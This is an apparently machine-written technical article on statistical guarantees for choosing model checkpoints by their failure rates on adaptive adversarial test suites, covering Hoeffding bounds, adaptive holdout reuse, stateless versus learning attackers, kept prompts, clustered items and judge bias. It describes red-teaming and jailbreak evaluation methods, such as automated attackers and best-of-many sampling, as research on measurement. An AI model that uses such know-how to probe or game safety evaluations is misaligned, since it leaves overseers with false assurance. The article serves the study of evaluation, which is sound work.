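# Generalisation guarantees for checkpoints selected on adaptive adversarial test suites

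## Checkpoints, adversarial suites and the basic bounds

A checkpoint is a saved version of a machine-learning model. Developers save copies as training changes the model's numerical weights, so one training run produces a series of related models. They must then choose which one to release or train further. Where safety matters, developers commonly run every candidate on an adversarial suite, a set of prompts built to make a model misbehave, and prefer the checkpoint that fails least often. A generalisation guarantee for that choice is a mathematical bound on how far the chosen checkpoint's failure rate on new prompts of the same kind can be from its rate on the suite.

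The standard guarantees assume that the prompts are drawn independently from a single distribution and that the checkpoints do not depend on the test results. Ordinary development violates both assumptions, because developers train new checkpoints in response to old scores and red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) write new prompts to attack old checkpoints.

The OLMo 3 family of open models shows what kinds of checkpoints a developer can choose from. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) ran 16 checkpoints of one OLMo 3 model on the same 76 tasks. One came from the end of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), one from the end of direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and thirteen from between steps 50 and 1,375 of the final reinforcement learning stage. The last was the released model. Closed models have intermediate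 checkpoints too. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes a passage in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it evaluated two "partially-trained snapshots" alongside the final model.

A model's final checkpoint can be less safe than an earlier one. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints on two public collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of prompts. The instruction-following branch fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose again with preference optimisation, and finished at 3.9%. On AILuminate, the same branch rose from 4.8% after fine-tuning to 9.8% at the end, so a developer who took the final checkpoint by default would have doubled the measured unsafe rate. Developers can also use such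 tests to decide whether a model is used at all. OpenAI required an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of its GPT-6 Astra before that use began.

### How a suite is made

People write the attacks in some suites. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes practitioners who write adversarial data sets themselves and then judge whether the responses are harmful, though many leave the judging to classifiers or other language models because the data sets are too large to read. Some were unsure whether a prompt with inconsistent effects counts as adversarial. Anthropic says its tests of prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model reads while it works) include external red-teamers and a live bug bounty, in which outsiders look for successful attacks.

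Other suites come from automated attackers. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three models: a Challenger writes the prompt, a Target answers it, and a Judge decides whether the answer is a failure. The Challenger often starts from a seed, which is an existing test case or scenario that it turns into a prompt. The person, program or model that makes this conversion is called the attack procedure, and it is stateless if it carries nothing over from one seed or checkpoint to the next. CART's Challenger is not stateless, because it uses the results of earlier rounds.

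The simplest source of test prompts is a fixed collection that everyone reuses unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AgentHarm, with 100, 400 and 260 cases respectively. In practice, studies also combine and compare sources. For example, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compared its own attacker with three human experts who followed a protocol, templates from public benchmarks and an earlier automated attacker. Mathematically, who wrote a prompt matters less than what the writer knew about the checkpoints.

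### Failure rates and hidden prompts

The failure rate of a checkpoint is the expected share of tests on which it misbehaves, under a stated way of producing the tests. Write $D$ for the distribution that produces the prompts, $c$ for the checkpoint, and $h(x,y)$ for the judge's verdict on response $y$ to prompt $x$: 1 for misbehaviour, 0 otherwise. Then

$$R(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim c(x)}\,[h(x,y)].$$

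Latif and colleagues define their "expected unsafe rate" in this form and point out that it depends on the judge, the prompts and the settings for generating text, as well as on the model. Nobody can observe $R(c)$ directly. What a test run on $n$ prompts yields is the empirical failure rate,

$$\hat{R}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i, y_i),$$

so that 80 failures on 1,000 prompts give 8%. Some testers sample several responses to each prompt and average them. The $n$ in the bounds below is still the number of prompts, because ten answers to one prompt are not evidence about ten prompts.

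Prompts are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) if each is drawn separately from the same distribution $D$. This condition is easy to violate without noticing. For example, if a suite of 1,000 prompts consists of ten paraphrases of each of 100 original prompts, and a checkpoint always treats the ten alike, the suite provides only as much information as 100 prompts.

A holdout is a set of test items that the developer hides from training and development and uses to choose or judge checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports one group of safety benchmarks that the developers ran during training and four more that they held out. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), a study of detectors for unsafe turns in conversations, makes the same separation on a smaller scale. The researchers trained a detector for 20 epochs (passes over the training data), scored it on a development set after each one,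 and kept epoch 8 without using the test set to choose it. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, treats choosing a model and estimating its performance as separate tasks. The separation matters here because the researchers used the development score to choose epoch 8, so that score is no longer a neutral estimate of how good epoch 8 is.

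Cross-validation uses a small set for both selection and scoring by splitting the items, choosing on one part, scoring on the other, and repeating over many splits. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compared checkpoints from every 25th training step up to step 200, on 100 prompts. For each of 200 random splits, the researchers picked the checkpoint with the highest hit rate, their success measure, on 50 prompts and measured its hit rate on the other 50. The held-out rates came within 0.003 of those reported for the full set, which is good evidence that choosing among eight checkpoints did little to distort the results in this case. The 200 splits are not independent confirmations, though, because they all draw on the same 100 prompts. If those prompts happen to be unrepresentative, every split is affected.

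### Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

Suppose a developer has 1,000 hidden prompts and 50 checkpoints, and accepts a 5% probability that the guarantee is wrong. The first question is how much a single checkpoint's failure rate on those prompts can differ from its true failure rate, if the developer fixed the checkpoint before anyone drew the prompts.

The usual answer is Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963. Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (a reprint), bounded the probability that a sum of independent quantities strays far from its expected value, using only the range in which each quantity can lie. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the formula for sums. For an average of $n$ verdicts between 0 and 1 it becomes

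$$P\big(|\hat{R}(c) - R(c)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

In words: the chance of an error of size $\varepsilon$ or more, in either direction, shrinks exponentially as the number of prompts grows. To turn this into a margin, set the right-hand side equal to the permitted error probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2000}} \approx 0.043.$$

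With 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points, so a checkpoint that fails on 80 prompts has an interval from 3.7% to 12.3%. The confidence level means that over many draws of 1,000 prompts, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true failure rate. A developer who cares only about underestimating that rate can use one side of the inequality, with $\ln(1/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(2/\delta)$, which reduces the margin to 3.9 points. Halving either margin takes four times as many prompts.

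These margins are wider than they need to be, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1 and does not account for low failure rates varying less from sample to sample. The Wilson interval, an approximate method for proportions that Latif and colleagues used in their audit, runs from about 6.5% to 9.8% for the same 80 failures. Under Hoeffding's bound, 1,000 prompts would be too few to settle a difference like the one between 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench.

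Each step of the derivation uses an assumption, and it pays to keep them apart.

- The verdicts lie between 0 and 1. A judge that answers yes or no satisfies this automatically.
- The prompts are independent. Without independence the exponential need not hold at rate $n$. For the suite of paraphrases above, the honest figure is $n = 100$, and the margin grows to 13.6 points.
- The prompts all come from $D$. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for independent quantities with different distributions, but the average would then estimate a mixture of failure rates, and calling it $R(c)$ would be a mistake.
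- The checkpoint does not depend on the prompts. Only then are the verdicts on a given checkpoint themselves independent draws with expected value $R(c)$.

The last of these causes most of the problems. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) helps explain why. A data set is "bad" for a model if the model's score on it is far from the model's true error. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that bad data sets are rare for each individual model, but it does not determine which ones they are, and they can differ from model to model. If a developer uses a suite to build a checkpoint, that suite may be one of the rare bad ones for that checkpoint. In the worst case, every suite is bad for the checkpoint it helped produce, even though the inequality still holds.

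What the developer needs is a guarantee for all the candidates at once. The union bound supplies it for a list. For any events $A_1, \dots, A_k$,

$$P(A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_k) \le P(A_1) + \dots + P(A_k),$$

or in words, the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Let $A_j$ be the event that checkpoint $j$'s score misses its true failure rate by more than the margin. The events need not be independent, which is fortunate, because all 50 checkpoints face the same 1,000 prompts and an odd sample can mislead about many of them together. But each term in the sum needs a valid bound of its own, and for that Hoeffding's inequality requires checkpoints that do not depend on the prompts. With 5% for each of 50 checkpoints the sum is 250%, which is useless as a probability. With 0.1% for each it is 5%, and the developer may pick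 any of the 50 after seeing the scores, at the price of a wider margin for every one.

### Selection dependence and prompt dependence

There are two ways for development to undermine these steps, and the remedies differ.

Selection dependence means that a checkpoint depends on earlier results from the same items the developer now tests it on. In an artificial example, attackers disguise harmful requests in 80 ways, such as a screenplay or a poem, and each disguise makes up 0.5% of the distribution. The disguises form 40 pairs, and the developer can make the model refuse one disguise in a pair only by making it comply with the other. The remaining 60% of prompts never cause a failure, so every possible checkpoint has a failure rate of exactly 20%. Among the 1,000 hidden prompts, however, one disguise in most pairs will by chance be somewhat more common than the other. The developer tests a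 first checkpoint, then switches each of the 40 pairs in turn, retesting after each switch and keeping it only if the score improves. After 41 tests, the final checkpoint fails on about 15% of the hidden prompts but still on 20% of new ones. This gap is larger than 4.3 points, even though the prompts were an i.i.d. sample and the developer saw only scores.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give everyday examples of adaptively reusing a holdout set, such as tuning a model's settings on it and submitting repeatedly to a machine-learning competition.

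In prompt dependence, the prompts depend on the checkpoints because someone wrote or kept them in response to what a checkpoint did. Suppose an attacker drafts 50,000 prompts, finds that checkpoint A fails on 2% of them, and keeps those 1,000 as the suite. A's empirical failure rate is now 100%. Checkpoint B, from a separate training run that didn't use these prompts, also fails on 2% of the drafts, but only 300 of those failures are in the suite. B's failure rate on the suite is therefore 30%, which makes it look far safer than A, even though the two are equally safe on the original drafts. The distortion comes entirely from how the attacker chose the prompts, since neither checkpoint was changed in response to any result.

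How much lower B's score is than A's depends on how well attacks transfer from one model to another. *AdversaBench* (2026) reports that prompts generated against a model with 8 billion parameters also worked on a much stronger one with 70 billion, so a suite written against one checkpoint can be informative about others, although its prompts were still selected for beating the first. In CART, each result influences the next prompt, so the prompts also depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues found more failures this way than by replaying fixed prompts, for every model with a baseline to compare. They warn that their figures do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment, because the search deliberately concentrates on weak spots.

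A suite can contain both prompts that a checkpoint trained on and prompts chosen because they defeat it. Suppose attackers discover that role play works on checkpoint A and fill a suite with 1,000 role-play prompts. The developer trains checkpoint B to refuse them. The attackers find that role play fails on B, so they replace half the suite with 500 translated requests that succeed. B passes all 500 old prompts, because it trained on them, and fails all 500 new ones, because the attackers kept only prompts that defeat it. Its score of 50% reflects only how many prompts the attackers chose to replace. The old prompts bias the score upward and the new ones bias it downward, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

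Real programmes follow a similar pattern, though less extreme. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, and uses the results to make the model more resistant. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it means that the scores of successive versions are not 1,000 independent test results for a model fixed beforehand.

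Statisticians have known about the first problem since at least 1983, when David Freedman simulated data with no real relationship between the variables, picked out the variables that looked significant, ran a second regression on the same data, and found spurious significance. The general theory came later. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, credits the study of adaptivity in data reuse to Dwork, Hardt, Pitassi, Reingold and Roth. The field is now called adaptive data analysis, the theory of valid inference when the choice of later analyses depends on the results of earlier ones on the same data.

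The setting of adaptive data analysis closely matches selection dependence. Dwork and colleagues model an analysis as a sequence of steps, each of which receives the data set and the outputs of all earlier steps. Training a checkpoint in response to earlier scores is one such step. But in their model the data set is drawn once and "remains unchanged over the course of the analysis", so the model does not allow for new prompts written to defeat an earlier checkpoint. Adaptive data analysis therefore does not by itself cover prompt dependence, and bounds for adaptive prompts need a further argument about how the attack procedure produces them.

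## Deciding which failure rate the guarantee is about

The bounds so far concern the failure rate $R(c)$ under a stated way of producing the tests. Developers can produce adversarial tests in several reasonable ways, and the same checkpoint can fail 5% of the tests produced one way and 60% of those produced another way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the full specification of such a failure rate a probabilistic threat model. It consists of a criterion for a successful attack, a distribution over the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information.

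### Four possible targets

**The fixed-prompt rate.** A developer may care about the same population of prompts for every checkpoint, such as the jailbreak attempts users sent last month. If $D$ is the distribution of those prompts, the target is the rate $R(c)$ defined earlier, now written $R_D(c)$ to distinguish it from the other rates.

**The rerun rate.** Real attackers adjust their prompts to the model in front of them. A developer can imitate this by running the same attack procedure afresh on every checkpoint. Let $Q$ be a distribution over seeds and let $A(c,s)$ be the prompt that the procedure produces from seed $s$ against checkpoint $c$. Then, with $h$ again as the judge's verdict,

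$$R_A(c) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim Q,\; x \sim A(c,s),\; y \sim c(x)}\,[h(x,y)].$$

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses similar notation, in which the attacker is a probability distribution over prompts given a seed, and the seeds have their own distribution. Under this target, two checkpoints may never be tested on the same prompt, but they share the seeds and the procedure.

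**The worst-of-set rate.** Here the developer writes down a finite list $\mathcal{A}$ of attack procedures and counts a seed as a failure if any of them succeeds on it, each running once:

$$R_{\mathcal{A}}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim Q}\Big[\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} h(x_A, y_A)\Big], \qquad x_A \sim A(c,s),\; y_A \sim c(x_A).$$

The worst-of-set rate can be much higher than the success rate of the best single attack. If one attack succeeds on 30% of the seeds and another succeeds on a different 30%, the worst-of-set rate is 60%. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured the gap for variants of two attack families on 100 harmful requests. The share of requests on which at least one variant succeeded was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the best variant's success rate.

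**The future rate.** What most people want to know before a release is how often the checkpoint will fail under the attackers it is going to meet. Let $F$ be the distribution of attack procedures that people will use after release and $Q_F$ the distribution of their goals. Then

$$R_F(c) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim F,\; s \sim Q_F,\; x \sim A(c,s),\; y \sim c(x)}\,[h(x,y)].$$

Testers cannot sample from $F$ at the time of the test, because $F$ includes procedures that nobody has invented yet.

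### What a finite test can bound from above

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the fixed-prompt rate from above when the prompts are i.i.d. and the checkpoint does not depend on them. It does the same for the rerun rate if the attack procedure is stateless. For the worst-of-set rate, the only additional requirement is that the developer run every listed attack on every seed. The maximum of several yes-or-no verdicts is itself a yes-or-no verdict, so each seed still yields one number between 0 and 1. Running 36 attacks of the same size takes 36 times as much computing as running one, but the margin stays the same.

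No finite test bounds the future rate without an assumption that connects $F$ to the attacks in the test. If someone found an attack next year that worked on every seed, this year's test results would still be the same. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists eight assumptions that adversarial robustness research relies on without validating, and ranks "a fixed attack suite represents safety" as the most consequential. It notes that new attacks routinely bypass suites previously considered sufficient.

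Developers sometimes aim for a worst case that is broader than a list but still has limits, such as any prompt under 500 words. Nobody can try all such prompts, so testers search. To see what a search can establish, take a checkpoint that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Let $W(c,s) = 1$ if some permitted prompt makes the checkpoint fail on seed $s$, and let $G(c,s) = 1$ if the search finds one. A search cannot find a prompt that does not exist, so

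$$G(c,s) \le W(c,s) \;\text{ for every seed, and therefore }\; \mathbb{E}[G(c,s)] \le \mathbb{E}[W(c,s)].$$

If the search succeeds on 80 of 1,000 seeds, the one-sided margin of 3.9 points gives 95% confidence that the worst-case rate is at least 4.1%. The upper limit is still 100%, because the search may have missed a working prompt for every one of the other 920 seeds.

Research on image classifiers ran into this problem early. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) traces it to work from 2018, in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that a family of defences appeared robust because the evaluation was broken. Some attacks are weak because they maximise a substitute that is easier to optimise than the error itself. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that even an input that perfectly maximises such a substitute can cause no error. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) similarly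 objects that common collections of attacks fall short of the worst case by an unknown amount.

A failed search can still be evidence if the tester knows how the search performs on other models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of a procedure that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt then has a probability of 0.1 if the model is dangerous and 0.9 if it is acceptable, which shifts the odds ninefold towards acceptable. If the procedure breaks 90% of both kinds, a failed attempt gives no information. These rates are hard to know for a new checkpoint. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) derives conditions under which a finite search comes close to the full worst case, for example when the candidates lie densely enough among the permitted inputs, but the derivation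 holds only within a local linear approximation of the model. The paper recommends reporting a failed attack together with the search procedure used.

### How a stateless attack restores the i.i.d. setting

Treating the attack as part of the measurement solves the apparent difficulty with the rerun rate, which is that the attacker writes every prompt against the checkpoint under test.

1. The developer fixes the checkpoint $c$ and the attack procedure $A$, and then draws $n$ seeds independently from $Q$.
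2. For each seed, the procedure starts from the same initial state with fresh random numbers. It may send the checkpoint many drafts and revise them after each reply. When its budget runs out or it is satisfied, it submits a final prompt $A(c,s)$.
3. The checkpoint answers and the judge gives a verdict. The developer combines the attack, the answer and the verdict into one loss, $L(c,s) = h\big(A(c,s),\, c(A(c,s))\big)$.
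4. With $c$ and $A$ fixed, each loss depends only on its own seed and on the random numbers for that seed. Those are independent from one seed to the next and have the same distribution, so the losses $L(c,s_1), \dots, L(c,s_n)$ are i.i.d. with expected value $R_A(c)$.
5. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies, with $n$ equal to the number of seeds.

The guarantee still holds even though each checkpoint gets different prompts, because the sample now consists of seeds rather than prompts. All 50 checkpoints in the running example can share the same 1,000 seeds, and the union bound covers them as before.

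The formula does not use the number of prompts. If the procedure sends up to 20 drafts for each of 1,000 seeds, the checkpoint may answer 20,000 prompts, but $n$ is 1,000. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, likewise counts a multi-pass adaptive attack as one trial with its own fixed budget.

A stateless attacker model may still have trained for months on other checkpoints, provided that the developer freezes it before drawing the seeds and clears its working memory after each one. It may also adapt freely within a seed. Human attackers are harder to fit into the scheme because they remember tricks that worked on earlier seeds.

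The reduction removes prompt dependence but not selection dependence, so the bound no longer covers checkpoint 12 if the developer trains it in response to checkpoint 11's results on these seeds.

### What goes wrong when the attacker learns between seeds

Step 4 fails if the attacker carries information forward, because the loss on seed 200 then depends on the 199 seeds before it. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance, on each seed, of discovering a trick that works on that seed and every later one, and never succeeds without it. In a test with 50 seeds, the expected failure rate is about 22%, although in 60% of such tests the attacker never finds the trick and the measured failure rate is zero. With 1,000 seeds, the expected rate is about 90%.

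The checkpoint is the same in both tests, but its score depends on how long the attacker had to learn, so there is no single rate for the average to approach. Hoeffding's inequality would put a margin of 19 points around a score of zero on 50 seeds, even though the attacker could start succeeding every time after one more seed.

Actual red-teaming systems learn in subtler ways. Zhang and colleagues' CART, the automated attacker described earlier, keeps a mean risk score for each category of harm and uses it to choose which categories to target in later rounds. Paulus and colleagues go further by training the attacker and the defending model together, so both change after every batch. Bounds for such attackers need other tools, or a larger unit than the seed.

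### Prompts that testers keep because they worked

Red-teamers build many suites by trying prompts and saving the ones that make the model misbehave. Because a language model's output is usually partly random, some of those prompts worked by luck.

Suppose a checkpoint fails with probability 0.2 each time it answers any prompt in one half of a distribution, and never fails on the other half. Its true failure rate is 10%. A tester drafts 10,000 prompts, runs each once and keeps the roughly 1,000 that caused a failure.

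| Test of the same checkpoint | Prompts | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, kept prompts only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Second run, kept prompts only | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| New prompts from the original distribution | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The checkpoint is the same in the first two rows. A developer who had done some safety training between them would have seen failures fall from 100% to 20% and might have credited the training with the whole drop.

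The second run removes one error and leaves another. It no longer counts the lucky verdicts that got the prompts into the suite, but the suite still contains none of the prompts that never fail. In general, if $p$ is a prompt's own failure probability and $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ is its variance across prompts, the expected rate on the second run is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = \mathbb{E}[p] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

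In the example this is $0.10 + 0.01/0.10 = 0.20$. The second term is zero only if all prompts are equally dangerous.

If the drafts were i.i.d. and the tester decided on each one separately, the kept prompts are still i.i.d., but they come from the distribution of prompts on which this checkpoint has failed once. The 20% is a correct estimate of the failure rate on that distribution, and a Hoeffding margin around it is valid if the second run uses fresh responses. It is not an estimate of the failure rate under $D$. To estimate that rate, a developer has to keep the drafts that did not make the checkpoint fail as well as those that did.

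A different kind of benchmark shows the same two effects. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) examined 1,202 cells of a benchmark that compares success rates with and without an added skill. The researchers used some of the trials to select cells where the skill seemed to do harm, then measured those cells on trials they had held back. The average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9, so most of the apparent harm was noise. But the 95% interval for the held-back trials excluded zero, so the selected cells really were somewhat worse than average.

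In red-teaming, *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when a prompt had to get a harmful verdict ten times in a row instead of once. The drop disappeared when the researchers removed the randomness from the judge, so at least some of the luck came from the judge rather than the model under attack. Some of the test sets had only ten prompts, so the figures are rough.

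Kept prompts also distort comparisons with other models, as in the earlier example of checkpoints A and B. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), researchers filtered legal multiple-choice questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20.4% of them with the question hidden. Most other models also gained little from the answer options alone, but GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, got 51.5% right. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that after filtering with strong models, all scores on two language-inference collections fell between 35% and 45%, close enough that a few answers could change a model's rank.

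### Why 1,000 prompts can count as 50

Test authors often produce prompts from templates. A template might be a letter from a worried parent with a gap for the harmful request, which the author fills in 20 ways. With 50 templates, that makes 1,000 prompts.

Like the paraphrases in the earlier example, the 20 variants are not independent, because they share the feature that most affects the outcome. A checkpoint that complies because of the worried parent will probably do so for many of the 20 requests, and one that recognises the letter as a pretext will refuse most of them.

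Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models. For groups of $m$ items whose results have correlation $\rho$ within a group, it is

$$1 + \rho(m-1),$$

and dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size. With 20 variants per template, a correlation of 0.1 reduces 1,000 prompts to about 345. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 95, and perfect correlation leaves 50.

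Nobody knows $\rho$ in advance, and it can differ between checkpoints. The safe choice is to average the 20 verdicts for each template. Each average lies between 0 and 1, and if the author drew the templates independently, the 50 averages are independent too. Hoeffding's inequality then holds with $n = 50$ for any correlation. With the union bound over 50 checkpoints and a total error probability of 5%, the margin is

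$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \cdot 50/0.05)}{2 \cdot 50}} \approx 0.28,$$

or about 28 percentage points. A thousand independent prompts would have given 6.2. With templates, a checkpoint that fails on 8% of the suite could have a true failure rate of 35%.

This is pessimistic when the variants are only weakly correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the data. They equal the ordinary standard errors when there is no correlation and grow to match counting each group as one observation when the correlation is perfect. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. That corresponds to roughly 1,000 independent questions, which is still more than the number of passages.

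However, clustered standard errors are approximate and tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum, so the suite in the example is right at that minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues more generally against intervals of this kind when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points. The 28 points are the defensible figure for a guarantee that has to hold.

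The developer can validly claim the smaller margin only by changing which failure rate the guarantee covers. If the developer cares only about these 50 templates and draws the 20 requests for each independently, all 1,000 verdicts are independent, and the margin of 6.2 points is valid for the average failure rate on these templates. The result gives no information about new templates, which attackers can write.

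If an author writes 1,000 seeds by varying 50 scenarios, the seeds are not independent, even if the attack is stateless, so the sample size is the 50 scenarios.

### When attack success rates are comparable

A developer who selects a checkpoint compares attack success rates (the usual name for failure rates in red-teaming). Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for such a comparison to be meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, a condition they call conceptual coherence, and must measure those quantities validly.

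Their main example of incoherence is a paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one. For the new method, the researchers had sampled 392 responses to each request and counted a success if the most promising response passed the judge. For the older method, they had sampled one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is

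$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model without using any attack and sampled 50 responses to each with high randomness. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on the same model, though a different judge scored the responses.

Changing the attack settings can also reverse rankings. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on the model Vicuna. One led by 32 points under the original settings but trailed by 50 after the researchers changed the number of responses and how the search was arranged. They used only 50 requests and do not claim statistical significance, but differences this large are hard to attribute to chance. In checkpoint selection, the attempt budget and the rule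 for combining attempts are part of $A$, so they must be the same for every checkpoint.

Validity is harder to ensure, because it depends on the prompts and on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published collection and found only one where complying would clearly violate the policy in question. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a high failure rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

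The judge can create a difference between two checkpoints that are equally safe. Let $\alpha$ be the true failure rate, $t$ the share of real failures that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}] = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. For one system, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses, so the measured failure rate is 46%. For the other, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe responses, so the measured rate is 60%. Adding prompts narrows the margin of error but does not correct the bias in these measured rates.

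Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with real judges in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. They ran eight automated judges on identical responses from two Llama models. Human labels put the models' failure rates at 4.2% and 5.0%, with no real difference between them. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier reversed the order, giving 4.4% and 1.9%, but that gap was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The moderation classifier flagged 34 responses from the second model that the human annotator considered safe, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Because the human labels came from one person, they are only a reference point.

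Checkpoints from a single training run are more alike than two Llama models, but safety training often changes how a model refuses, and a longer refusal that names the dangerous subject could trigger the same error. If the developer knows $t$ and $f$ for a checkpoint, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}] - f}{t - f}.$$

For the system that scored 46%, this gives $(0.46 - 0.16)/0.60 = 0.50$, as it should. The correction also divides the margin by 0.60, so 4.3 points become 7.2 even when $t$ and $f$ are known exactly. In practice, the developer has to estimate $t$ and $f$ from human-labelled responses, and needs a separate labelled sample for each checkpoint whose refusals look different.

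## Choosing among checkpoints that were fixed before testing

In the simplest case, the developer completes the list of checkpoints before anyone draws the hidden prompts. No checkpoint can then depend on the test results, so Hoeffding's inequality holds for each one, and the union bound extends it to the whole list.

### A margin for every checkpoint at once

Let $K$ be the number of checkpoints on the list. For each of them, the probability of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Adding these probabilities gives

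$$P\big(|\hat{R}(c_j) - R(c_j)| \ge \varepsilon \text{ for some } j\big) \le 2K e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the finite-list bound:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \cdot 50/0.05)}{2000}} \approx 0.062.$$

With 95% confidence, all 50 scores are within 6.2 percentage points of the true failure rates. This margin therefore holds for the selected checkpoint whatever rule the developer uses to pick it, such as the lowest score or a compromise between safety and usefulness.

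The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates because $K$ appears inside a logarithm. It is 7.0 points for 500 checkpoints and 7.8 for 5,000. However, $K$ has to include every checkpoint the developer could have chosen after seeing the results. If the developer tests 200 checkpoints and drops the worst 150 from the report, $K$ is still 200.

The developer doesn't have to divide the 5% equally. If the final checkpoint is the likely choice, the developer can assign it 2.5% and split the rest among the other 49. The margin is then 4.7 points for the final checkpoint and 6.4 for each of the others. The developer has to decide on the division before seeing any scores.

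Hoeffding's inequality is especially loose when the selected checkpoint has very few failures. A checkpoint with true failure rate $r$ passes all 1,000 independent prompts with probability $(1-r)^{1000}$, which is below 0.1% once $r$ exceeds 0.7%. With an error probability of 0.1% for each of the 50 checkpoints, a perfect score therefore gives an upper limit of 0.7% on the checkpoint's failure rate, while the one-sided Hoeffding limit is 5.9%.

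Sometimes the developer only needs to know whether a failure rate is below a limit, such as 10%. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) gives a test for this that combines a few human labels with many verdicts from an automated judge. The method averages the judge's verdicts, then corrects that average using the average difference between human labels and judge verdicts on items that have both. The corrected average is unbiased even if the judge is biased, and the method adjusts how much it relies on the judge as labels come in. The guarantee holds at any sample size but covers one candidate at a time, so a developer with 50 checkpoints would run each test at an error probability of 0.1% to keep the overall error probability within 5%.

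### How much worse the winner can be than the best candidate

The checkpoint with the lowest score, $\hat{c}$, may not be the one with the lowest true failure rate, $c^*$. But whenever all the scores are within the margin,

$$R(\hat{c}) \le \hat{R}(\hat{c}) + \varepsilon \le \hat{R}(c^*) + \varepsilon \le R(c^*) + 2\varepsilon.$$

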